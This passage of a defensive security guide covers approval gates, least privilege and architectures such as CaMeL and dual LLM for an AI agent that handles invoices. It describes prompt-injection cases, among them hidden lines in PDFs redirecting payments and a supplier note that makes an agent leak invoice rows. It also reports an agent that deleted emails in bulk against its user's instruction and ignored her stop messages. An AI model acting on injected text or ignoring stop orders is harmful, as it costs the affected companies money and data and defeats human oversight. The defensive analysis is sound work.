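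To apply Meta's rule, a company must first decide which systems are sensitive. An agent that can only send email from the accounts department's address has no private data, yet it could tell every customer to pay into a new account. The address is itself a sensitive system, and the rule covers this risk only if the company treats it as one. Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads nothing from outside the company has only two of the properties the rule restricts, but it can still pay the wrong supplier.

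A limit on the permissions an agent can combine within a session must also count those it has given up. An agent might read a supplier's email, give up its access to the mailbox, and then ask for access to the accounts. It never holds both permissions at once, but the supplier's text is still in its prompt. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) therefore keeps the properties attached to a session after the permission has gone, passes them on to any sub-agents, and does not let an agent start a fresh session for itself. This works only if the session's memory disappears when the session ends. If the invoice agent copies a sentence from an invoice into the supplier's notes field, another session may read it a month later as the company's own data.

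David C recommends a simpler rule, which he credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This is stricter than the Rule of Two, and it also indicates what the agent may still do. A supplier may submit an invoice and ask about its status, so the invoice agent could still do both after reading a supplier's email. Once the company had confirmed who sent the email, the agent could also look up that supplier's own purchase orders. It could not search the rest of the register or prepare a payment. Applied strictly, the rule moves most of the three-way match out of the model and into ordinary software, which is better at comparing numbers.

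### Patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea in six agent designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so each design gives up some generality.

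| Pattern | How it works | What it costs | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Developers must foresee every request | Cause the wrong listed action, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | It cannot change course after reading | Alter the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
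| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | The work must split into independent pieces | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | The model with tools works with placeholders for text it cannot read | Corrupt the values behind the placeholders |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, and software runs it | The program must allow for every case | Corrupt the values the program uses |
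| Context-minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot draw on the original wording | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

How much usefulness these restrictions remove depends heavily on the system's job. For an assistant that manages email and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to remove little, because the contents of a message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, since it can no longer check whether its first results answer the question. A fixed list of commands makes an assistant that organises files completely resistant to injected text, but removes most of the flexible searching that made a language model attractive.

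A narrow set of permitted actions can also be less safe than it appears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two ordinary commands, finding files and moving them. An injection could still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If a single model reads everything, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents too. With map-reduce, a separate, isolated model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then do no more than get itself wrongly classed as an invoice, which its creator could have achieved by sending a fake one.

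### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. It would work as follows in the invoice agent.

1. A privileged model receives the company's task ("process the invoice in this message") and a list of tools, but not the message. It writes a short program to extract the details, find the supplier, compare the invoice with the order, and then create a draft entry or put the invoice on hold.
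2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the PDF, the interpreter gives the PDF to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as a name, an amount and an account number.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may receive it. *SPA* (2026), which presents a related design, explains that CaMeL calls these records capabilities. The privileged model never sees the values.
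5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the records with that tool's policy. The policy for payments might require the account number to come from the supplier register. A number from the PDF fails this test, so the interpreter refuses the call.

Suppose the PDF contains a hidden line saying that the finance manager has approved a new bank account. At most, this line could make the quarantined model return a wrong value. The model cannot add a step to the program.

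*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Separating the models fixes which actions run and in what order, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are true, so CaMeL also needs policies. In the invoice agent, the quarantined model might still report £9,000 for an invoice of £900. Ordinary software can catch this by comparing the figure with the purchase order, which the company's own staff wrote. If the account number always comes from the register, a forged invoice in a real supplier's name pays the real supplier, so the forger gains nothing. A dishonest supplier could still overcharge within the limits of an open order.

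Foerster and colleagues tested the limits of the design by applying it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to prepare for every pop-up and login page without seeing any of them. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on an earlier benchmark whose tools had clear names and purposes. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. An attacker could also mislead them with a fake cookie notice, because the program included a branch for clicking on cookie notices. The researchers had left out CaMeL's policies because a click at some point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

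For a business, this is a strong reason to connect an agent through named tools such as "create draft entry" rather than through the screen. Invoice handling also suits the design because the steps are the same every time, so a programmer can write the program once and leave out the privileged model.

Before an agent reads anything untrusted, *APEX* (2026) draws up a contract listing what the task authorises, then checks the agent's actions against it. No attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. Attacks that APEX's developers adapted to it also failed, though the record of earlier defences is a reason to wait for independent tests. The contract does not cover harmful content inside an authorised action. If the task is to reply to an email, and the attacker's email determines what a truthful-looking reply contains, APEX still allows the reply to be sent.

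### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and applies the same labels to anything derived from it. In an example from Microsoft that involves no attacker, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply may draw on either, and only Alex is allowed to read both. The software therefore won't let the agent write to Marco without asking first.

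The drawback is that once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it produces afterwards is labelled sensitive too, and the software blocks more and more ordinary work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents, without running any language models, and counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When four of a task's 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with letting agents communicate directly, because the coordinator picks up a label from every message it passes on. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents helped, but no arrangement eliminated the problem, and the researchers conclude that such systems also need a safe way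 to remove labels.

*APPA* (2026) reads untrusted data in a temporary side branch that can return only an answer in a fixed form, which keeps the main agent's labels clean. It scored between 64.2% and 91% for usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. However, an answer in a fixed form can still be false. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that designers often relax their guarantees to keep such systems usable. FIDES, Microsoft's version of information-flow control, has an option to let through values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they carry little information, but its evaluation left this option off. In an accounts department, a false yes to "has the finance manager approved this?" could be as useful to a fraudster as a page of instructions.

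Some of these designs have reached products, but mostly as experiments. A Sophos employee wrote in SC Media in 2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent among those that had not. Microsoft has since become an exception, or nearly one. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that the company's toolkit for building agents now includes FIDES, with a quarantined model. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot also has optional support for labels, but only for selected tools. Microsoft marks both as experimental. In the toolkit, data from a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, so one missing label can undo the protection. A business buying a finished invoice agent should ask the vendor which design it uses, because the availability of these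 tools is little guide to how any particular product is built.

### Permissions, refusals and credentials

Companies can apply older security practices without waiting for new designs. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program has only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read the accounts mailbox but not the chief executive's, and it never needs to delete a purchase order. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* distinguishes the permissions an agent holds by default from a wider set, fixed by its owner, that it can obtain for a task. The invoice agent might start with only the right to read new messages and gain the right to create one draft for each invoice, but it could never gain the right to edit bank details.

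Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They consider the most important measure to be refusal by default, in which software outside the model rejects every tool call that no rule explicitly allows. If the designer leaves a useful action off a list of permitted actions, staff will soon complain, but a harmful action left off a list of forbidden ones will be allowed. The specialists also want the company's existing access system to filter records before they reach the model. A prompt telling the model to withhold certain records is no substitute, because someone may get the model to ignore it.

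A company can set many of these limits in its infrastructure. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) covers agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software. It matches each property in the Rule of Two to a control that administrators already have. Tool permissions determine what the agent can read from outside, access roles determine which sensitive systems it can reach, and network rules block all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. The network rules may not prevent every leak, as EchoLeak illustrates, because an approved destination may pass data on.

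A model can reveal any credential in its prompt, such as a password or a digital key to other software. The SC Media article recommends that a separate program hold the key and attach it to the agent's requests. But if the agent can choose where a request goes, it may send the key to an attacker's address. A safer tool has a fixed destination and lets the agent supply only a few values, such as an invoice number and an amount. Keys should also expire quickly, for example after ten minutes, so that a stolen key soon stops working. Expiry doesn't restrain the agent while the key is valid.

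### The most the agent could lose

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent release small payments without the finance manager. The agent's exposure is then easy to calculate:

maximum loss = cap per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped

If an agent can make ten payments an hour of up to £2,000 each, and six hours pass before someone stops it, the company could lose up to £120,000. This figure assumes that every payment is fraudulent and that the bank recovers nothing. It is useful when nobody can estimate how often attacks succeed, because the calculation doesn't depend on that rate. The figure holds only if software enforces the hourly limit. The agent's normal pace can't be used instead, because an attacker can send a thousand invoices at once.

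A daily cap of £20,000 reduces the loss to £20,000, provided the six hours fall within one day. The agent reaches the cap after an hour, and the loss then stops growing until midnight, however long it takes someone to notice. The cap prevents an even larger loss over a weekend.

| Time until stopped | £2,000 per payment, ten an hour | With a daily cap of £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, within one day | £120,000 | £20,000 |
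| 60 hours, from Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 6 a.m. | £1,200,000 | £80,000 |

The weekend figure is £80,000 because the 60 hours span parts of four calendar days and the cap resets each day. A weekly cap would stop the daily limits from adding up.

A limit on each payment is not enough by itself. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) acknowledges that, in its own design, an agent can split a forbidden goal into permitted steps, and a checker with no memory will allow every one. A fraudster who wants £12,000 can send six invoices for £2,000 each. The software that enforces the daily cap must therefore keep a running total, and all copies of the agent must share it, because five copies with separate £20,000 caps could lose £100,000 in a day.

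The formula also fails for actions whose harm comes later. Suppose the agent could edit bank details, and it changed the account of a supplier that the company pays £30,000 a month. If nobody noticed for two months, the company would lose £60,000 through payments that the finance manager had released in good faith. The agent would have taken only one action and made no payments itself, so no sensible cap would prevent the loss. The agent should therefore not have the power to edit bank details. The same is true of leaking data, because limiting the number of leaks per hour does not recover what has already leaked.

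### What the limits cost the accounts department

The Sophos employee has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful. He writes that people want an agent to read their data, understand the outside world and take action, and that this combination is the dangerous one. This is a serious objection to strict limits on a general assistant, whose users expect it to do whatever they think of next. The invoice agent's work, however, is narrow enough for the company to see how each limit would make the agent less useful.

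| Power | Limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | A model without tools returns a few fields in a fixed format | An explanation in a covering letter goes to the clerk |
| Matching | Ordinary software compares the fields with the order and delivery record | Invoices with unusual layouts or part-deliveries wait |
| Choosing the account | Only from the supplier register | A supplier that changes banks waits for a telephone call |
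| Sending email | Standard questions, only to addresses in the register | The clerk writes anything out of the ordinary |
| Paying | Up to £2,000 each and £20,000 a day | Larger invoices wait for the finance manager |

On a strict count, this arrangement as a whole still has all three of Meta's properties, because the fields come from an outsider's PDF and lead to a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would let the fields through, reasoning that a number in a fixed format cannot contain an instruction. Both views are reasonable. The number can still be wrong, so the arrangement depends on checking it against the company's own records and having a person decide the cases that do not match.

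Most of the burden falls on exceptions, which a careful accounts department would have checked anyway. The payment limits, however, can stop ordinary work. Coupa's agent prepared payments that averaged $8,400 and totalled about $800,000 per working day. A business with invoices of that size would have to accept a far larger exposure or leave nearly all its payments to the finance manager. In the second case, the agent would still do the reading, matching and drafting, but someone else would release the money, which is how Coupa's customers already use it.

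## Asking a person before the system acts

Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent like the one that handles invoices, usually in the form of a person's approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 could pause and ask someone to approve an action. The pause protects the company only if something other than the model blocks the action until someone approves it.

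### Why "ask me first" is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she said so. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer, and Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that her real inbox was so much bigger that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to fit the model's limited prompt. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails in bulk. It kept going after she sent three messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

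Nobody had attacked the agent. Yue's instruction was only part of the prompt, and once it was gone, nothing else prevented the model's output from triggering the delete command. An instruction that stays in the prompt is not much safer, because the model may still fail to follow it. Wang and colleagues say that relying on such rules is no better than asking the agent "to promise to behave". Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and classified reliance on the agent's compliance as no known enforcement. With an approval gate, the email software would have blocked every deletion until Yue confirmed it, whatever the prompt contained by then.

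### From proposal to payment

Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay £8,400 for invoice 4711. A gate could work as follows.

1. The agent requests a tool call that names the supplier, the account, the amount and the invoice.
2. Software outside the model applies the company's rules, under which any payment above £2,000 needs the finance manager's approval.
3. The software stores the exact request with the evidence for it and pauses the task.
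4. The finance manager opens an approval application, reads the request and decides. The application holds the credential that lets the task continue, so the agent cannot continue it alone.
5. If she doesn't answer within a set time, the request goes to her deputy. If nobody answers, the software refuses the payment.
6. Before paying, the software checks that neither the request nor the relevant records have changed. It pays once and marks the approval as used.
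7. It records who decided, when, and what they approved.

Most of these steps follow *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The sixth comes from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which points out that an approval can go out of date. If the company blocks the supplier an hour after the finance manager approves the payment, her approval no longer reflects what she would decide. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to one action and to the state of the records at the time, and any relevant change cancels the approval. The approval also still counts as used after a crash, so restarting the software cannot pay the invoice twice.

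EffectMatch also checks what the action did. In one example, a person approves changing an invoice's status to "paid", but an automatic rule in the database adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch compares the changes with the approved result before the database makes them permanent, and undoes both the status change and the notification. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change and let every correct one through. EffectMatch can't hold a bank transfer for checking in this way. If a payment request goes out and the bank's reply is lost, it marks the result as unknown and stops any work that depends on it, and someone has to find out whether the bank paid.

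### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

The second step needs rules for which actions require approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to apply the result, in which software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then runs anything on a permitted list, and sends the rest to a person. This is less strict than refusal by default, because a person can still approve an action that no designer foresaw. A company can combine the two by refusing any tool that isn't on its list and asking a person about unusual uses of the tools that are.

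A low-impact action can be hard to reverse, and a high-impact one can be easy to reverse. A £15 payment is hard to recover but matters little. A change to a supplier's bank details takes seconds to reverse, but that only prevents a loss if someone notices the change before the next payment goes out. The people sorting actions should therefore consider how long a mistake is likely to go unnoticed, as well as whether the software can undo it.

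AWS also considers the circumstances of a request, such as an odd time of day or a sudden run of similar requests. As a baseline, it would let an agent read data without approval, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and apply stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

AWS wants fixed rules to sort the requests, because injected text could also mislead a language model that rated them. Even without an attacker, the agent is a poor judge of which requests need approval. If it mistakes a new bank account for the supplier's usual one, it will also classify the payment as routine and won't ask for approval. AWS allows a model's rating as an extra input if fixed rules check it. A cautious company might let the model request additional approvals but never waive one, so the agent could still ask the clerk when it can't identify a supplier.

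### What the reviewer needs to see

Some products that Wang and colleagues examined ask the user little more than whether to allow an action. Many others show the raw command, which a programmer may understand but an accounts clerk probably won't. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and surveyed another 115. They conclude that a request should make clear what the action will do and whether the user can reverse it, and should distinguish what the agent may do from what the user meant it to do.

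For invoice 4711, "Add payment to batch?" would be nearly useless. A better request might read:

> Pay £8,400 to Harlow Castings for invoice 4711? You may not be able to recover this money. The amount matches the order and the delivery record. The account number comes from the supplier register, where a clerk changed it on Monday after receiving an email. The register has no record of a telephone check.

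The finance manager can see, in plain words, what approval will do and where the account number came from. The last two sentences matter most, and they describe an event from days before the request. A reviewer who saw only the payment would have found nothing wrong.

These facts should come from the company's records, since an agent that has misread an email will give a confident explanation based on the misreading. AWS includes the agent's reasoning in the material for the reviewer, which may help the reviewer find a mistake, but the reasoning should appear separately from the recorded facts on the screen.

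Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, which a single "no" button doesn't do. The finance manager might reject a payment because the goods haven't arrived, in which case the agent should try again later. If she rejects it because she thinks the supplier is fake, the agent should stop preparing payments to that supplier.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

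Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested an approval screen designed around the combined effect of an agent's steps. In their main example, an agent reconciles supplier invoices for a user who wants the outside auditor to receive only the totals. A supplier's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

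In the Cumulative Consent Ledger design, a monitor records every tool call and never uses the agent's own account of its work. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links it to everything the agent read to make it. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the recorded events. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the effect with the restriction and decide.

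To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful requests.

| Interface | What it shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
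| Exact action | The details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The user's restriction and every earlier step, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is less certain that organising the information helped. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain. Decisions were faster with the ledger than with the log, but still took about twice as long as with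 the plain prompt.

The volunteers saw only correct statements about consequences. A real monitor can miss a link, and a confident but wrong statement might mislead a reviewer more than no statement. The researchers did not test this with people, but they measured the monitor separately. It detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. They also let it block actions without asking anyone. Two small language models had carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. With blocking, these numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

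These results required a complete record of what the agent did. With gaps in the record, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete. Blocking every action the monitor couldn't assess reduced the completion of legitimate work to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence. This seems a better use of a clerk's time than confirming actions the software can already assess.

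### How often to stop and check

Checking every step wastes time when the agent is usually right, but checking only at the end can mean repeating a long task because of an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

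The model turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirmation time + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnosis + correction + redoing + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* at which the first error could occur. Diagnosis means inspecting the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing means repeating those from *m* to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the expected time to finish the task after step *k* if the software places the remaining checks optimally. A program works backwards from the last step, which always has a check. For each starting point, it chooses the next check that gives the smallest *T*.

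One test task, filling a shopping cart, had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.875⁸, or about 34%, so a single check at the end will find a mistake about two times in three. Each step takes 20 seconds to redo. If the mistake was in the first step, the agent must repeat 160 seconds of work, most of which an early check would have avoided.

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule of checks with a single final check in a study of 48 people supervising simulated agents. The schedule reduced the average time per task from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule under their model had a check at nearly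 every step when the agent got 70% of steps right or fewer, and one check at the end when it got 99% right. The accuracy rates in the study came from agents available in 2025, so a company with a newer agent should measure its own rates before copying the schedule.

The model minimises time, on the assumption that the agent can redo a bad step. This works when the invoice agent spends an hour reconciling a supplier's yearly statement, because everything it produces is a draft, but not when it makes payments, because an error could lose the money. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave compulsory checks on high-stakes actions to future work.

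### When a review is worth its cost

For an action that the company can't easily undo, a simpler calculation is more useful. Leaving aside any legal duty to involve a person, it is worth asking when

probability of harm × catch rate × loss > cost of review

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful payment would lose £50,000, and a review costs £1 (three minutes of a clerk's time at £20 an hour). Reviews then save more than they cost only if the catch rate is above 0.2. At a catch rate of 0.9, each review prevents an average loss of £4.50, but at 0.15 it prevents only £0.75.

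| Catch rate | Average loss prevented per £50,000 payment | Smallest loss that justifies a £1 review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | £4.50 | About £11,100 |
| 0.2 | £1.00 | £50,000 |
| 0.15 | £0.75 | About £66,700 |

A reviewer also stops some legitimate payments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people using the ledger rejected 17 of 120 legitimate requests, or about 14%. If each wrongly rejected payment costs £10 in delay and extra work, the average cost of a review rises from £1 to about £2.40. The review is still worth doing at a catch rate of 0.9. Clerks who seldom see a harmful request would probably reject fewer legitimate ones than the volunteers did, but they might also catch fewer harmful ones.

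The probability of harm varies greatly between actions. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 emails announcing new bank details were forged, and acting on a forged one could cost £60,000 over two months. A glance at the email costs £1 and catches 15% of forgeries, preventing an average loss of £90 per email. A telephone call costs £10 and catches 90%, preventing £540. Both checks are worth doing, but the call prevents another £450 of losses for an extra £9, so the company should always make it.

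The formula treats each review as separate, but AWS warns that sending every action to people leads them to approve without looking, so adding a review that is barely worthwhile may lower the catch rate for all the others. The formula also averages losses over many cases, which makes sense when the company can absorb each loss, say £50,000, but not when a single loss would bankrupt it. The agent shouldn't have the power to cause a loss that large, however carefully someone reviews its requests.

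### One action, a whole plan or two people

Most of the products that Wang and colleagues examined request approval for one action at a time. The reviewer knows exactly what will happen, but a single programming task can produce dozens of requests. Some systems request approval for a plan instead. Devin, a coding agent, has its user approve a plan before it starts and review the finished changes afterwards. This greatly reduces interruptions, but a plan leaves out details that nobody knows yet. A finance manager who approves "pay every invoice that matches its order" approves a method without seeing any amounts or payees. Plan approval works best when, as with Devin, a person also sees the result before it takes effect.

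A payment batch falls between the two, because it lists every payment but asks for only one decision. The batches that Coupa's agent prepared averaged about 171 payments. If a manager spent 33 seconds on each payment, as the ledger's users did on each request, one batch would take more than an hour and a half, and few managers will spend that long. The approval screen should therefore put first payments, changed accounts and unusual amounts at the top, and let the manager approve the rest together.

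Companies can also require two people to approve an action, which AWS reserves for higher-risk actions. If each reviewer independently has a catch rate *c*, the second adds *c*(1 − *c*) to the combined rate, because they can only stop what the first one missed. In the £50,000 example, if both have a catch rate of 0.9, the second raises the combined rate to 0.99. This prevents another £0.45 in expected losses, so it is not worth paying £1 for. If both have a catch rate of 0.5, the second raises the combined rate to 0.75 and prevents another £1.25. A second reviewer adds most when each one catches about half of the harmful actions.

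Requiring two people to approve an action assumes that they judge independently, but two people who read the same screen may easily make the same mistake. If the second reviewer assumes that the first one checked, the second review adds nothing. Giving them different jobs is better. For example, a clerk could telephone the supplier while a finance manager compares the payment with the budget. For high-stakes actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents agree and that a person also approves. Agents built on the same model may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

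### Run, ask or never

People tend to choose "ask" when they are free to write the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people without software backgrounds set rules for an assistant that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and participants later approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules sent back to them. They may have chosen "ask" partly because the categories were so broad. "Never spend money", for example, would have stopped the assistant from booking a ride the user wanted. Yan suggests narrower rules, based for instance on the recipient or the amount, which can settle more cases in advance.

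The invoice agent's work is regular enough for such rules.

| Action | If it goes wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox; look up orders and deliveries | Little direct harm | Run |
| Create a draft entry | The clerk deletes it | Run |
| Send a standard question to an address in the register | A supplier receives a needless email | Run |
| Pay a matched invoice of up to £2,000, within £20,000 a day | The company may lose up to £2,000 per payment | Run |
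| Pay a larger invoice, or pay any supplier for the first time | The company may lose the full amount | Ask the finance manager |
| Add a supplier | Later payments may go to a fraudster | Ask the clerk, who telephones; a colleague then clears the record |
| Send any other email | The company can't take it back | Ask the clerk |
| Edit bank details; delete records or logs; change its own permissions or limits | The loss may continue unnoticed | Never |

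A person should approve the first payment to any new payee, even a small one, because fraud usually requires a new payee. If one in 100 first payments were fraudulent, a reviewer who caught 90% of the fraudulent ones would prevent an average loss of £13.50 per £1,500 invoice. If one in 10,000 routine payments were fraudulent, the same review would prevent an average loss of less than 14 pence per invoice of that size.

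The "never" rules apply only to the agent. When a supplier does change banks, the agent can pass the email to the clerk, who telephones the supplier and edits the register herself. The company can also relax some of the "ask" rules as it gains experience. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine actions if each one covers a specific operation, leaves a record and can be withdrawn. For example, the clerk might approve a second standard email about missing delivery notes, but not all future emails to suppliers. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which someone can cancel. Because the action goes ahead if nobody is watching, a countdown would suit a draft entry but not a payment made at night.

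## How many bad actions people and automated reviewers catch

How well an approval gate protects a company depends on how many bad actions its reviewers catch. In the earlier example of a £50,000 payment, a £1 review was worth its cost only if the reviewer caught more than 20% of bad actions. In a 2026 experiment on coding agents, 1,053 people caught 13.6%. An automated reviewer stopped 89% of the same actions, though the company that sells it commissioned the experiment.

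### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. A research vendor supplied the 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

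The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. In the payment example, a reviewer who catches 17% prevents an average loss of £0.85 per review, and one who catches 5% prevents £0.25, so neither covers the £1 cost of the review.

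The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had no projects of their own to lose and some may have thought a command could do no real harm in a test environment. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't give the number of harmless commands that each side refused, which matters because a useless reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

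Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better, stopping 45% of harmful requests even with the plainest prompt. But half of the requests they reviewed were harmful, and each person made only 12 decisions. A clerk who approves supplier payments may see hundreds of legitimate requests for each fraudulent one, which is closer to the situation of Anthropic's testers. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare.

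### What the two reviewers catch together

If people and software make different mistakes, a company could catch more bad actions by using both than by using either alone. Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
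| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The remaining 110 got past both.

If the testers and auto mode made their mistakes independently, about 100 dangerous commands (910 × 116 / 1,053) would have got past both. The actual number was 110. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than the 16 or so expected if the mistakes were independent. If every tester had seen a different command, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some dangerous commands probably look ordinary to both people and software.

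In the payment example, where the average loss without any review is £5, adding a tester's approval to auto mode would prevent another 3 pence of loss. This poor return applies to a hurried person reading the same text as the classifier. A second check with a catch rate of 0.9 would have stopped about 104 of the 116. Such a check would probably need information that the first one lacked, such as confirmation from the supplier by telephone.

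### Why people approve so much

Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. If one in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but that isn't a catch rate either, because people turn down plans for many reasons, including a preference for another design. The rejections do suggest that people who readily approve commands will read and object when asked about the direction of the work.

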